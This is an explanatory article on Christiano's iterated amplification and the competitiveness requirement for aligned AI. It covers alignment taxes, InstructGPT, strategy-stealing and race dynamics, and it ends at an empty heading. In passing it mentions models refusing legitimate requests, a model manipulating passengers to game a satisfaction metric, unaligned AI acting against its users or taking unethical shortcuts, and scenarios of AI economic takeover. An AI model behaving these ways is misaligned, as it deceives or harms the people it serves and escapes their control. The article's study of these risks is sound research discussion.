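# The competitiveness requirement in iterated amplification

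## What is iterated amplification?

Iterated amplification, often called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a method for training AI systems to do work that is too hard for their trainers to do, or even check, on their own. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it in blog posts from 2016 on, and in 2018 he and two colleagues published the first experiments with it from the AI company OpenAI. In each round of training, a person answers hard questions with help from several copies of the current model, and a new model learns to produce the same answers without the person. Copies of the new model then help the person in the next round. Christiano wanted the resulting system to be aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its users want, and also capable enough to compete with systems built without concern for alignment.

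The method addresses the lack of a training signal for tasks that people can't judge directly. A machine-learning system needs this signal, a measure of how well it is doing, to improve. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, points out that the signal needs a source. In Go, a program can count the score. For labelling photographs, a person can supply the right label or mark the model's attempt. But nobody can confidently judge a plan for a large city's transit system by looking it over.

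People could still train a model on such a task by rewarding the plans they like, but the model would then learn to produce plans that people like, which may be far from the best plans. They could instead wait to see how each network performs, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) puts the delay at ten years for every new data point. If they used a quicker measure, such as reported passenger satisfaction, a model that optimized hard for it might manipulate the passengers, because that may be easier than improving the buses. Ordinary human feedback works up to roughly the limit of the judge's own ability and becomes unreliable beyond it.

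### One round, step by step

Suppose a city has to choose between two plans for its bus network. One runs frequent buses along a few main roads, and the other runs many routes, each with a bus or two an hour. H is the person who has to answer which plan to choose, and X is the current model.

H first writes down a smaller question that would help her answer, such as which plan would serve residents better, and hands it to a copy of X. She then asks another, perhaps about total cost, and then one about what could go wrong. The copies can work one after another, so she can use earlier answers to frame each new question. After a fixed number of questions, she weighs the answers and writes down a verdict. This requires facts and also value judgements, such as how much longer it is acceptable for some people to walk so that others wait less. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the model would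 learn those judgements along with the skill.

*Amplification* means making a system more capable by letting it, or a human, call on many copies of a weaker trusted system. The 2018 paper writes the combination of person and copies as Amplify^H(X). The combination is slow and uses a lot of resources, but it only has to perform better than X alone. If ten copies working together do 10 per cent better than one, X can still improve by learning from the combination.

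The next step is *distillation*, which means training one fast model either to reproduce the slow amplified system's answers or to give answers that the system grades highly. In the 2018 version, the model sees the question about the two bus plans and learns to predict H's final verdict from a training example that leaves out the steps in between. Training must also cover each smaller question and its answer separately, because X must be able to answer when H asks one. If training succeeds, the new X immediately gives roughly the answer that H and several copies of the old X took some time to assemble. Christiano preferred the other kind of distillation, in which the model learns from the amplified system's grades. In both kinds, the amplified system is the *overseer*, the source of the training signal.

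H then works with the new X. When she asks it which plan costs less, its answer draws on an earlier round's work on construction, maintenance and disruption to traffic, and she can spend her own effort on something harder. Distillation usually loses some ability, because the fast model imitates the slow system imperfectly. According to *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, an outsider's account written in 2019, a round is worth running only if amplification adds more ability than distillation removes.

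The process can start from an untrained model. At first X answers at random and is no help to H, so she answers only the questions she can handle alone, such as how many buses an hour a ten-minute service needs. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X to answer questions that break up into easy ones, X learns to answer these too, and the process repeats with harder questions. In practice the rounds merge into one continuous training run, in which the answers X learns to copy keep improving as X improves.

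The target grows quickly from round to round. Suppose H always asks three subquestions and distillation loses nothing. The first useful model then stands in for one person working alone, the second for four people (H and three helpers), the third for thirteen, and the tenth for 29,524. Each round still needs only one H and a handful of calls to a fast model, whereas no city could employ a planning office of 29,524 people to settle one question.

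Even one H would be busy if she had to supply every training example. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model to imitate her part of the work, which is choosing the subquestions and combining the answers. That is a smaller thing to learn than the whole task, so they expected it to need much less human data. (In their experiments, all on toy problems, a hand-written program played the human.)

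The hope is that safety carries over from each system to the next. If the first system is trustworthy, and neither amplification nor distillation introduces an aim that the person would reject, then the last system is trustworthy too. Meeting each condition is an open research problem, and Christiano expected at least one of the two steps to contain nearly all of the difficulty.

### The tree of humans

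If the rounds continued forever and distillation were perfect, the result would resemble a hypothetical system that Christiano named HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is an idealised, unlimited tree of humans who delegate subquestions to copies of themselves. The planner at the top passes the cost question to a copy of herself. That copy passes the maintenance bill to another copy, who may ask yet another what a new bus costs to keep on the road, and so on without end.

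Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) derives something very close to HCH. It starts with an empty policy, ∅, which never does anything. Amplifying ∅ once gives ∅⁺, which is whatever a person can do unaided. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, which is whatever a person can do with help from ∅⁺. Each policy in the chain is a computation made entirely out of the behaviour of one human and her tools, and under some simple assumptions the chain converges to a fixed point. Nobody could ever run this fixed point, but if it cannot do a task, no number of rounds of amplification will produce a system that can.

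Iterated amplification therefore depends heavily on how much thinking people can divide up and delegate. *Factored cognition* means solving a task by splitting it into small subtasks, each done by a worker who sees only part of the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, made this its main project. In the design it presented in spring 2018, each worker gets a single question and a short time limit, such as fifteen minutes. She can ask subquestions, which go to other workers, and she knows nothing about the larger problem except what she can infer from the wording of her own question. In the bus case, someone might spend her fifteen minutes comparing two maintenance budgets without learning that they belong to rival networks.

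The restriction is meant to make the reasoning explicit, though it seems counterproductive if the aim is a good bus network. No worker stays long enough to develop an unspoken feel for the problem, so whatever influences the verdict has to pass through a written question or answer. A bad verdict would then have to result from a series of small steps, each of which someone was willing to endorse. Ought's project was partly an attempt to find out which kinds of thinking still work under this restriction.

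### The general scheme and its best-known form

Asking a person to split questions the way she would explain them to a colleague is only one way to amplify a model. The general scheme combines any procedure that makes a model more capable but slower with any procedure that trains a fast model on the result. Christiano meant the term to cover any such combination, and he did not think the human was essential. He considered it reasonably likely that a later version would start from a simple core of *corrigible* reasoning, which leaves people able to correct the system, rather than from a person.

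AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, shows how little the scheme can depend on human explanation. Its neural network suggests moves, a search procedure calls on the network many times to look ahead and choose better ones (amplification), and the network then learns to predict what the search chose (distillation). Christiano drew the comparison in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), where he observed that if powerful AI ended up looking like AlphaGo Zero, a safe form of amplification could be used in it directly. The rules of Go determine who won, which gives the program an outside standard that a city planner lacks. In the bus example, Christiano and colleagues could define a good answer only by how a person divides the question and combines the answers to its parts.

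The versions also differ in how the fast model learns. In *imitative amplification*, it learns to copy the amplified system. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats this as probably the most straightforward of several proposals built on the same basic framework. When people argue about whether iterated amplification could be practical, they usually mean the human version, with its tree of questions in plain language. Objections to that version may not apply to the others.

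The most important comparison for judging whether iterated amplification is practical is with *end-to-end training*, which trains a model on its final results without prescribing intermediate steps. To plan a bus network this way, a developer might build a detailed simulation of the city, let the model propose networks, and reward it for short simulated journeys at low cost. The developer wouldn't tell the model which factors to consider, such as maintenance or ridership, or in what order. The model could use any pattern that raised its score, including ones no planner could put into words. This freedom is much of the appeal of machine learning, because the developer doesn't have to know how to solve the problem.

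Distillation allows some of the same freedom. The distilled model doesn't have to reproduce the tree of subquestions, and Christiano and colleagues expected that it might learn to treat a problem as a whole where the tree had split it into parts. But it is trained to match an answer that people reached by steps they chose, whereas end-to-end training targets a measured result, and the measurement may leave out something the city cares about.

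### Prosaic AI and the rival to match

Christiano's choice of rival follows from an assumption about where powerful AI will come from. *Prosaic AI* is his term for powerful systems that developers build by scaling up known methods, with more data, more computing power and better engineering, but no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. In November 2016 he estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that people would build artificial general intelligence this way. He thought that was enough to make it the natural case to study first, partly because researchers already knew in outline what such a system would look like and so could begin at once.

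On this assumption, a developer who doesn't care about alignment will use deep learning (training large neural networks), generally end to end. A safe method has to keep up with that approach. A draft of *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* described a narrower target, a safe counterpart to programs that learn by playing against themselves. Christiano commented on the draft that he was interested in competing with all of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with deep learning more broadly. He hoped that people would use iterated amplification every time they wanted to train a system with deep learning.

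The agenda took shape over almost three years. Christiano described HCH in January 2016, set out capability amplification as a research problem that October, and argued for working on prosaic AI a month later. In February 2017 he wrote that any approach to alignment should be secure, competitive and scalable. He compared amplification with AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Ought was presenting its factored cognition project by the spring of 2018, and Christiano's paper with Shlegeris and Amodei appeared that October. OpenAI still called the idea very early-stage then, and had not yet tried it with a human in the loop.

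The second of the 2017 demands, the competitiveness requirement, is that an aligned system should be nearly as capable as the best unaligned system anyone could build instead, and should cost nearly as little to train and run. Christiano argued that if it falls far short, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever is willing to accept the largest risk of catastrophe.

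## How competitive must an aligned system be?

A developer can easily avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead. Christiano used that example in February 2017 to explain why safety can't be the only goal. How much people have to give up to get it is what matters. Ideally, he wrote, they would give up nothing, and an aligned system would be as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. This ideal rules out three kinds of extra burden.

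An aligned system can be less competitive if it needs additional engineering for each new subject. Suppose a team has a safe method for planning bus networks but must design new safeguards before using it for hospital rotas, and again for tax advice. A rival with a general method only has to collect data for each subject. Iterated amplification would have this problem if people needed a different way of splitting up questions in every field, and *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* raises the possibility that there are far too many such ways for people to find them all.

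A safe method may also be uncompetitive because it needs much more data or computation. Methods that rely on human judgement are vulnerable to this problem because a simulator can score, for example, a bus network far more cheaply than a person can. If a safe method needs a person's opinion wherever its rival needs a simulated score, it will either cost much more to train or learn from much less data.

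Last, an alignment method must not restrict how developers build the system, either by requiring a particular technique or by ruling one out. This is probably the hardest condition to meet, because it extends to techniques that nobody has invented yet. For example, if other developers were getting better results by training with rewards, a method that worked only for models that learn by imitation would fail this condition, however cheap it was.

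A system built with no thought for alignment meets all three conditions, so competitiveness is only useful as a requirement alongside the two others that Christiano set out with it. He also wanted methods to be secure, so that a system never responds to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, and scalable, so that they work just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger rejected the opposite extreme of doing nothing, which has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe but leaves the world where it would have been anyway.

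Alignment researchers disagree about how much competitiveness matters. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano cares more about it than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does, and MIRI was also pessimistic about his approach to alignment in general.

### A share that falls towards zero

Christiano thought that society would be willing to pay something for alignment, and the more precise version of his standard allows for this. He would count a strategy as a success if its additional costs were *sublinear*, meaning that they grow more slowly than the system's total cost. The share of resources spent on alignment research and run-time overhead (extra computation each time someone uses the system) would then shrink toward zero as AI systems become more powerful.

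Let C be the computation that an unaligned system needs and A the extra computation that alignment adds. Alignment's share of the total is then A / (C + A). Compare a hypothetical method whose overhead is ten times the square root of C with two methods whose overhead is always a fixed percentage of C.

| Base computation C | Overhead of 10√C | Its share of the total | Share with a fixed 50% surcharge | Share with a fixed 1% surcharge |
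|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 1% |

The square-root method passes because, although its overhead grows from 100 units to 10,000, the rest of the system grows much faster. The 50 per cent surcharge fails because alignment takes a third of the total at every size. However, the surcharge adds less overhead until C reaches 400, so a team that tested both methods on small models and picked the one with less overhead would pick the surcharge.

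Taken literally, though, the standard can give odd results, because only the trend counts. The 1 per cent surcharge also fails because its share of the total never falls, even though it adds less overhead than the square-root method at every size up to a million. Nobody would turn down a safe method over a permanent surcharge of 1 per cent. Yet a method whose share fell extremely slowly would pass. If the overhead were C divided by its base-10 logarithm, alignment would still take 14 per cent of the total at a million units and nearly 8 per cent at a trillion. The standard is more useful as a warning that overhead measured on today's systems means little until someone knows how it grows.

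Christiano's definition also adds together two costs that behave differently, research and run-time overhead. A lab pays for a piece of research once, however large the systems that later use it, so research's share of the total falls almost automatically as systems grow. Run-time overhead recurs with every use. If each working copy of a model needs a second copy to check it, the overhead is 100 per cent however many copies run. Some losses don't fit into the sum, because if an aligned model can't do a task at any price, A is undefined.

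A rougher figure is easier to apply. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Chi Nguyen attributes to Christiano an estimate that a safe system needs to be about 90 per cent as efficient as its unsafe alternatives. The estimate appears in a footnote without a calculation, alongside the remark that social solutions can probably ease competitive pressure only if the gap is not too big. Christiano reviewed that part of the account, and none of the comments Nguyen printed disputes the figure, but this is slight support at best because he may not have checked the footnotes.

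If efficiency means output per unit of computation, a system that is 90 per cent as efficient as its rival needs 111 units to match what the rival does with 100, and alignment takes up a tenth of its total. The square-root method reaches that point when C is 8,100 and the overhead is 900. The 50 per cent surcharge leaves a system only 67 per cent as efficient as its rival, so it fails here too. The 1 per cent surcharge passes easily at every size, though it fails the falling-share standard. The results differ because the 90 per cent standard is about whether the gap is small enough to live with now, while the falling-share standard is about whether growth will close it.

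### The best AI anyone is making

Any such percentage needs a baseline, which Christiano calls an *unaligned benchmark*. This is a system that may well be unaligned and that alignment researchers have to compete with. In the bus example, the benchmark would be a planner that a developer with the same simulator and budget trained end to end in a simulated city. An aligned planner could easily beat the city's present planning office, or last year's model, and still fall far short of this benchmark.

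Christiano clarified the baseline in his comments on Nguyen's draft. Nguyen had described the ideal outcome of iterated amplification as a single system that improves itself until it becomes the strongest possible AI. Christiano thought this was too strong, and suggested replacing it with the best AI that developers could train with the data, computation and prosaic methods available. Elsewhere in the comments, he defined success as producing models competitive with "the best AI people are making anywhere".

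An aligned system doesn't have to solve problems that everyone else's systems also fail to solve, so the requirement is weaker in this respect than it first sounds. Christiano expected developers to train many separate systems with fairly narrow skills, because that seemed a better use of a model's capacity. He expected the aligned systems to look basically the same as the unaligned ones that people would have trained anyway. The comparison is then between two bus planners, or two legal assistants, that differ mainly in whether they are trying to do what their users want.

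The same baseline makes competitiveness a stricter requirement than usefulness. Nguyen had described a partial success in which iterated amplification produces a system that is very good at a few tasks, such as proving theorems. Christiano preferred to describe this as a case where aligned systems don't fully use the available techniques, data and computation, but are still good enough to help humans in important ways. Such a system might be very useful but would still fail the competitiveness requirement.

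The benchmark also changes as AI techniques improve. Nguyen points out that if somebody develops a more efficient way to train AI after researchers have made iterated amplification work, their work might have been in vain, apart from any general insights it produced. The ideal is therefore a competitive safe version of every potentially unsafe technique, including those not yet invented. No single successful test could show that this ideal had been met, which helps to explain why Christiano presented competitiveness as a goal to guide research rather than as a checklist for one product.

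### The alignment tax

Researchers now often call the gap between an aligned system and its benchmark an *alignment tax*, or sometimes a safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. The entry notes that the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost may be developers' time, extra computation or lost performance as well as money. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Christiano popularised the term.

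With no alignment tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so people must either deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* expects the actual tax to fall somewhere in between. Using a spreadsheet as the aligned system would mean a nearly maximum tax for most of the jobs people want AI to do. Christiano's 2017 ideal amounts to no tax, whatever the technique.

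Christiano used the idea in *Current work in AI alignment*, an Effective Altruism Global talk that the EA Forum's entry on the term dates to April 2020. The entry credits him with distinguishing two main ways to deal with the tax. One is to pay it, for instance by persuading individual developers to accept the cost or by helping them coordinate. The other is to lower it, which is the aim of technical work on competitive methods such as iterated amplification. The two complement each other because, as Christiano argued in 2017, a higher cost makes the coordination problem harder.

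A single measure of the tax obscures differences between kinds of shortfall. A system can match its rival's abilities but cost twice as much to run, or match it on both ability and running cost but become available a year later. Whether people would still use the system depends on which of these shortfalls matters to them, so several writers have divided competitiveness into parts.

### Capability, cost and time

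Daniel Kokotajlo searched the AI Alignment Forum for the word "competitive" and found that people usually meant how well a system performs, sometimes what it costs, and sometimes both. In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), he proposed separate terms. A system is *performance-competitive* if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems or better. It is *cost-competitive* to the extent that it is cheaper to build or operate. It is *date-competitive* if people can create it sooner than its competitors, or not much later.

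The third term was the real addition, because neither the falling-share standard nor the 90 per cent figure mentions time. Kokotajlo's example is a project whose system is twice as capable as its rival's and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build. The system easily passes on performance and cost. If the first powerful system settles who controls the future, it loses anyway. (Kokotajlo also described slower competitions, in which the date hardly matters and the same system would do well.)

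He suspected that Christiano's argument for working on prosaic AI was about timing. Someone might find a fundamentally different kind of AI that is easier to align and just as good, but this would not help if developers had already built powerful prosaic systems. So it makes sense to learn how to align the kind that may come first.

Kokotajlo applied the terms to some alignment proposals, warning that his verdicts were "mere hot takes". He judged iterated amplification decently date-competitive, but weaker on cost and performance. He thought value learning, by which he meant training state-of-the-art systems to have human values, would perform very well at a reasonable cost but take longer to get right. He ran no tests, so the verdicts are weak evidence about either proposal, but they show why there may be no single answer to whether a proposal is competitive.

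Nguyen wrote in a draft that the rounds of amplification and distillation might take anything from seconds to millennia. Christiano commented that they should run in parallel with ordinary machine-learning training and so take as long as it does, "no more, no less". If that held, the method would add no time to the training run, though developers would still have to make the method work before they could start.

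Two months after Kokotajlo's post, Hubinger divided competitiveness differently, separating how hard a system is to make from how well it works once made. *Training competitiveness* is whether a safe method can produce its system with about as much effort as rival methods need. In Hubinger's overview, the test is whether a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use the method without completely losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system does the tasks people want as well as rival systems do, and in particular whether it could fill the economic roles people want advanced AI to fill.

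Hubinger's test of training competitiveness is more lenient than Christiano's 2017 standard because it lets a team use its lead for safety. But the result then depends on how large that lead is. If a safe method adds four months to development, a team that is six months ahead can use it and still finish first, while a team that is three months ahead can't. A description of the method alone is therefore not enough to determine its training competitiveness. The falling-share standard doesn't require knowing who is ahead, so it is easier to apply to an idea that may be decades from use.

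Neither of Hubinger's definitions covers the resources needed to run the finished system. These matter for iterated amplification because the slow amplified system already gives better answers than the distilled model. A city could skip distillation and put every question to a planner working with ten copies of a model. If the plans were as good as any rival's, the system would be performance-competitive, but each answer would take ten model calls and part of the planner's afternoon. The system would therefore not be cost-competitive in Kokotajlo's terms, a problem that distillation is supposed to fix.

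### Measuring the tax on a real model

These definitions were written before there was a widely used AI product to apply them to. Around the start of 2023, Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, applied them to one in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He separated *performance taxes* (the aligned model does worse than an unaligned baseline), *development taxes* (the effort and expense of aligning it) and *time-to-deployment taxes* (the time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one aligned enough to release). His main example was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training its language model GPT-3 on human feedback to follow instructions.

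Leike defined the performance tax separately for each capability. If the unaligned model scores Z on a task and the aligned model scores less, there is a tax on that task, though there may be none on others. Developers had usually measured the tax as points lost on a standard test. Leike preferred to measure how much extra computation the aligned model needs when it answers to get back to Z, which expresses the lost quality as an expense to the customer. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computation, and the tax is 100 per cent.

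He also gave a case in which the model needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, and put the tax at 40 per cent. By the method of the first example it should be 30 per cent, because only three of the four attempts are extra. The higher figure would be right if the model discarded its first answer and wrote four new ones. On the same scale, Christiano's reported 90 per cent is a tax of about 11 per cent. Leike thought even 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, so a system that only just met Christiano's figure could be too expensive for some buyers.

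On this measure InstructGPT had mixed results. OpenAI found that training the first version made it worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training data back in removed most of the loss. But most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to ordinary models of similar size, which are hard to use because they aren't trained to help, so for these customers the performance tax was negative. In one comparison, on prompts that people had typed into OpenAI's public testing page, human judges on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, even though GPT-3's prompt included examples to guide it.

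The other two taxes were not. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. The work also took about nine months, because it had to go through several steps in order:

- collecting prompts and written examples of good answers
- training the model on those examples
- collecting people's comparisons between answers
- training a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer
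- training the language model against that reward
- having people evaluate the result

So the same model performed better than its predecessor, cost noticeably more to develop, and reached users most of a year later than it might have.

The development tax comes close to meeting the falling-share standard. Leike thought most of the cost didn't depend on the model's size, and that aligning a model ten times larger would have taken similar effort. If GPT-3 cost 100 units to develop and between 5 and 20 to align, the same alignment work on a model that cost 1,000 units would be 0.5 to 2 per cent of its cost. He added that labs in practice spend more on aligning larger models, because a more expensive model justifies a larger team. That needn't count against the method, since a lab may choose to spend more than the method requires.

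The delay also shrank. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse much of its data and code and produce a fairly good model in three months. He warned against projecting that trend forward, because developers will need AI systems to help them judge harder tasks, and the infrastructure for doing this well was still being developed. Iterated amplification is meant for those harder tasks, so the falling overhead of ordinary human feedback is poor evidence that the overhead of amplification would fall.

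The negative performance tax calls for similar caution because it depends on the baseline. OpenAI's customers were comparing InstructGPT with models that nobody had trained to be helpful. A rival indifferent to safety would have no reason to sell such a model. It could use the same kind of human feedback to make its model follow instructions, and leave out any restriction that users found annoying. Leike noted that the comparison between the small and large models did not account for content restrictions and other safety measures, which might add a tax of their own, for example when a model refuses a legitimate request. Measured against the rival Christiano had in mind, InstructGPT's performance tax could have been positive.

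## Would a costlier safe method really go unused?

OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to the models it replaced, so they gave up nothing by choosing it. The competitiveness requirement concerns cases where the safe system is worse value than a riskier one. Christiano expected riskier systems to spread in those cases unless people coordinated to prevent it, and he thought coordination would be hard.

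### The race argument

Suppose two companies sell planning software to cities. One trains its planner with a safe method that adds half to the price. The other leaves out the safety work and accepts some chance that its planner will one day act against the people it serves. Christiano's case for competitiveness extends this situation to AI in general, and it rests on four claims:

- several developers will be able to build powerful AI at about the same time
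- more efficient AI will bring its owners more influence over the future
- at least one developer will accept a greater risk of catastrophe to get that influence
- the others will find it hard to stop that developer, and harder still if safety is expensive

Christiano defended the claim about several developers in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He thought the first company with powerful AI would be working in a world already full of AI that was almost as good, so it would have little time to spare and no enormous profit to spend on caution. He considered this much more likely than what some people expect, which is that the company would be so far ahead that it could take its time.

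Efficiency can bring influence without a war. Christiano argued that if one of two countries were ten years ahead in technology, everyone would expect it to expand into space first and claim more of what is there. The slower country could then lose most of its share of the future. If property were perfectly secure, cautious people could ignore the race and use what they owned at their own pace.

In the same interview Christiano called competitive pressure, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem", but he added that the problem might still be a third as large without competition. Most people want nicer things next year, and many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even if they had no rivals. If his guess is roughly right, an agreement between rivals would solve only part of the problem, because it would remove the fear of falling behind but not the wish to get rich sooner.

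The claim about risk is easy to believe because it holds if even one developer accepts the risk. That developer does not have to be reckless, since someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated will not feel that they are taking a risk.

The argument's strength depends on the claim about coordination. Christiano expected society to pay something for alignment, so he wasn't arguing that any added cost dooms a safe method. A regulator can require safety that adds 2 per cent to the price of a planner without much resistance, and a company gains little by cheating. But if safety doubles the price, any company that evades the rule can charge half as much as its compliant rivals, and any country that rejects the rule gives its own industry the same advantage. The argument is therefore a reason to make the price gap as small as possible, though nobody has measured how large a gap people would tolerate.

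### A standard that researchers can check

Christiano had another reason for the requirement, which would hold even if people turned out to be good at coordinating. He thought researchers can often see that a method is plausibly competitive, but when a method falls short, it is very hard to tell by how much.

Suppose someone proposes a safe way to train AI that forbids learning from simulations. This clearly isn't competitive in general, because rivals will use simulations wherever they help. The size of the loss depends on how useful simulation turns out to be in ten years. It might be 1 per cent, or most of what the system could have done. A researcher who likes the idea will be tempted to assume that the loss will probably be acceptable. Christiano thought it was easier to stay honest under the stricter standard of requiring a method to be competitive in general.

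He also thought it would favour methods that last. Researchers don't know which techniques developers will be using when the danger becomes serious. A method that works with every technique they can foresee is more likely to work with an unexpected one.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Christiano's three requirements (that a method be secure, competitive and scalable) were very difficult to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. Christiano wanted to aim for something that would certainly be sufficient, and to settle for less only after finding a fundamental obstacle. Shah objected that researchers may never find the obstacle even if it exists. On security, for example, people might work for years on systems they could know to be robust, without succeeding or learning why they had failed, while the systems that developers actually trained turned out to be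 robust enough. Similarly, researchers might spend years trying to remove the last 20 per cent of a method's cost when buyers would have paid it.

Christiano had already said that if the requirements were impossible to meet, he wanted to understand exactly why, because that would guide less ambitious work and help people prepare for a future without a complete solution. He and Shah disagreed about how likely anyone was to reach that understanding by thinking. Shah was pessimistic but not very confident, because he could name a few cases where conceptual work had been very important. Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019 that there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving the alignment problem on paper in advance.

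Even if Shah is right, the standard can still help researchers choose between ideas, because they have to choose before they know what a shortfall would cost. It is much less useful for judging a finished method. By then people can measure the shortfall, and they would be foolish to throw away a safe system because it was 5 per cent too expensive.

### Matching a rival's strategy

Even if researchers produced competitive aligned AI, it might not be enough, because unaligned systems would also exist and might outmanoeuvre everyone else. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano offered a reason to think it would be enough.

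The name comes from the mathematics of games. In some two-player games an extra move can never hurt, so the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and they can't both win.

Christiano assumes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain similar influence. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it. Suppose people with aligned AI control nine-tenths of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI controls the rest. If the unaligned AI makes money by trading or builds factories in space, they can do the same, so its share should stay at about a tenth.

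The example also shows that slightly slower growth can do much more damage than a one-time loss. If alignment takes a tenth of people's resources once, their share falls from 90 per cent to 89 and stays there. If it instead slows their growth to 9 per cent a year while the unaligned AI's resources grow by 10, their share falls to 78 per cent after a century and below 9 per cent after five centuries.

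Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments. Wei Dai, discussing it with him in the comments, thought it made more sense as a goal, since people would have to work to make it true. If that proved too hard, they might do better to coordinate governments, or to seek a lead large enough to stop anyone from building unaligned AI.

Dai's main objection was that an AI can't both defer to its users and compete over the long term. Christiano wanted systems that respect their users' short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control. But users make mistakes. They may care too little about the distant future, and they can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An unaligned AI isn't held back by such users and can exploit their errors.

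Christiano replied that a short-term preference could be a broad wish to acquire flexible influence and keep control of it, not just a narrow instruction such as to start a car company. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples had been much narrower, like wanting an appointment on Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow preferences when arguing that the AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

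Christiano answered that the narrow versions were only candidates for the distillation step in iterated amplification. The system people ended up using would learn from an even smarter one, whose judgement of which resources were worth having would reflect all the knowledge that unaligned AIs had. Strategy-stealing therefore depends on how well amplification works, especially on whether the overseer can access the knowledge in its models. Christiano also conceded that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which a competitive safe method would not prevent.

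### When cost matters little

How much a shortfall in competitiveness matters depends on the kind of contest that decides the future. When Kokotajlo distinguished performance, cost and date competitiveness, he described three such contests. He offered them as illustrations and didn't claim they were the most likely outcomes.

In the scenario Kokotajlo called FOOM, AI systems in a single lab become capable enough to improve very rapidly and become much cheaper. Whoever gets there first gains a decisive advantage, so being early matters far more than low cost. Kokotajlo thought iterated amplification could reach the necessary level of ability, and that its extra cost would be a minor problem, because the first project to come close could attract huge investment, perhaps by being nationalised, before its AI had done any useful work.

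Gradual Economic Takeover is slower, with billions of AI agents coming to dominate the economy over several decades. No person, group or AI holds most of the power. The most successful designs shape the future, and they succeed by being good and cheap. A safe method with a permanent surcharge does worst in this scenario because buyers have decades to switch to something else.

In Final Conflict the economy changes just as gradually, but a few powerful factions spend almost ten years scheming against one another through propaganda and shifting alliances. Clever strategy wins, so each faction wants the best AI advisers it can get and cares much less about what they cost. An expensive safe method could do well if it produced advisers as good as any rival method's, but Kokotajlo doubted that iterated amplification would.

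Christiano expected many systems to be nearly as good as the leader, which fits Gradual Economic Takeover best. Someone who expects one project to pull far ahead has less reason to insist on low running costs, but more reason to worry about delay.

Kokotajlo also raised a problem for any plan that has aligned AI compete with unaligned AI. At least one unaligned system will take unethical shortcuts that the aligned ones won't, which gives it an advantage however efficient the alignment method is. He thought this advantage might be small, in which case it would decide the outcome only if competition were extremely intense.

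### Settling for less

MIRI was apparently willing to accept much less than Christiano wanted. One of the AI Impacts interviewers had heard people at MIRI describe the goal as an AI that could copy a strawberry without messing up anything else too badly. Christiano guessed that MIRI was more willing than he was to settle for an AI that does one thing, partly because it thought the alignment problem was harder.

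If MIRI is right about the difficulty, a narrow system may be the best anyone can get. But it would affect the race only if its one task could change the race, for example by helping its owners detect or prevent dangerous AI projects elsewhere. An AI that only copied strawberries would leave every other use of AI to competitors. Settling for a narrow system therefore requires a plan for using it to end the race, whereas Christiano's approach was meant to work while the race went on.

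Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, relaxes the requirement differently. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* he calls the strictest standard *fully competitive safety*. People who met it could safely build increasingly powerful AI, up to the limit of what is possible, and keep pace with even extremely incautious rivals. Carlsmith thinks it is enough to meet a weaker standard, *adequately competitive safety*, which only requires safe methods to be competitive enough to keep humans from losing control of AI, given the competition that actually exists.

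That is hard to dispute as a definition of success. A safe method that doubles costs may be adequate if all the leading developers are careful, but even an extra 20 per cent may be too much if a reckless developer is close behind. Carlsmith adds that nearly every developer has reason to avoid losing control of its own AI, so better information about the risk could make a reckless developer more careful. Sharing safety techniques would also make it cheaper to be careful.

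Nobody can tell in advance how large a disadvantage a safe method can have and still be used. That depends on who will be competing in the crucial years and how much risk they will take. In his argument about honest research, Christiano said that people are bad at this kind of forecast. A researcher could agree with Carlsmith about what would be enough and still aim for full competitiveness, because that goal doesn't require knowing who the rivals will be.

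### Could everyone agree to hold back?

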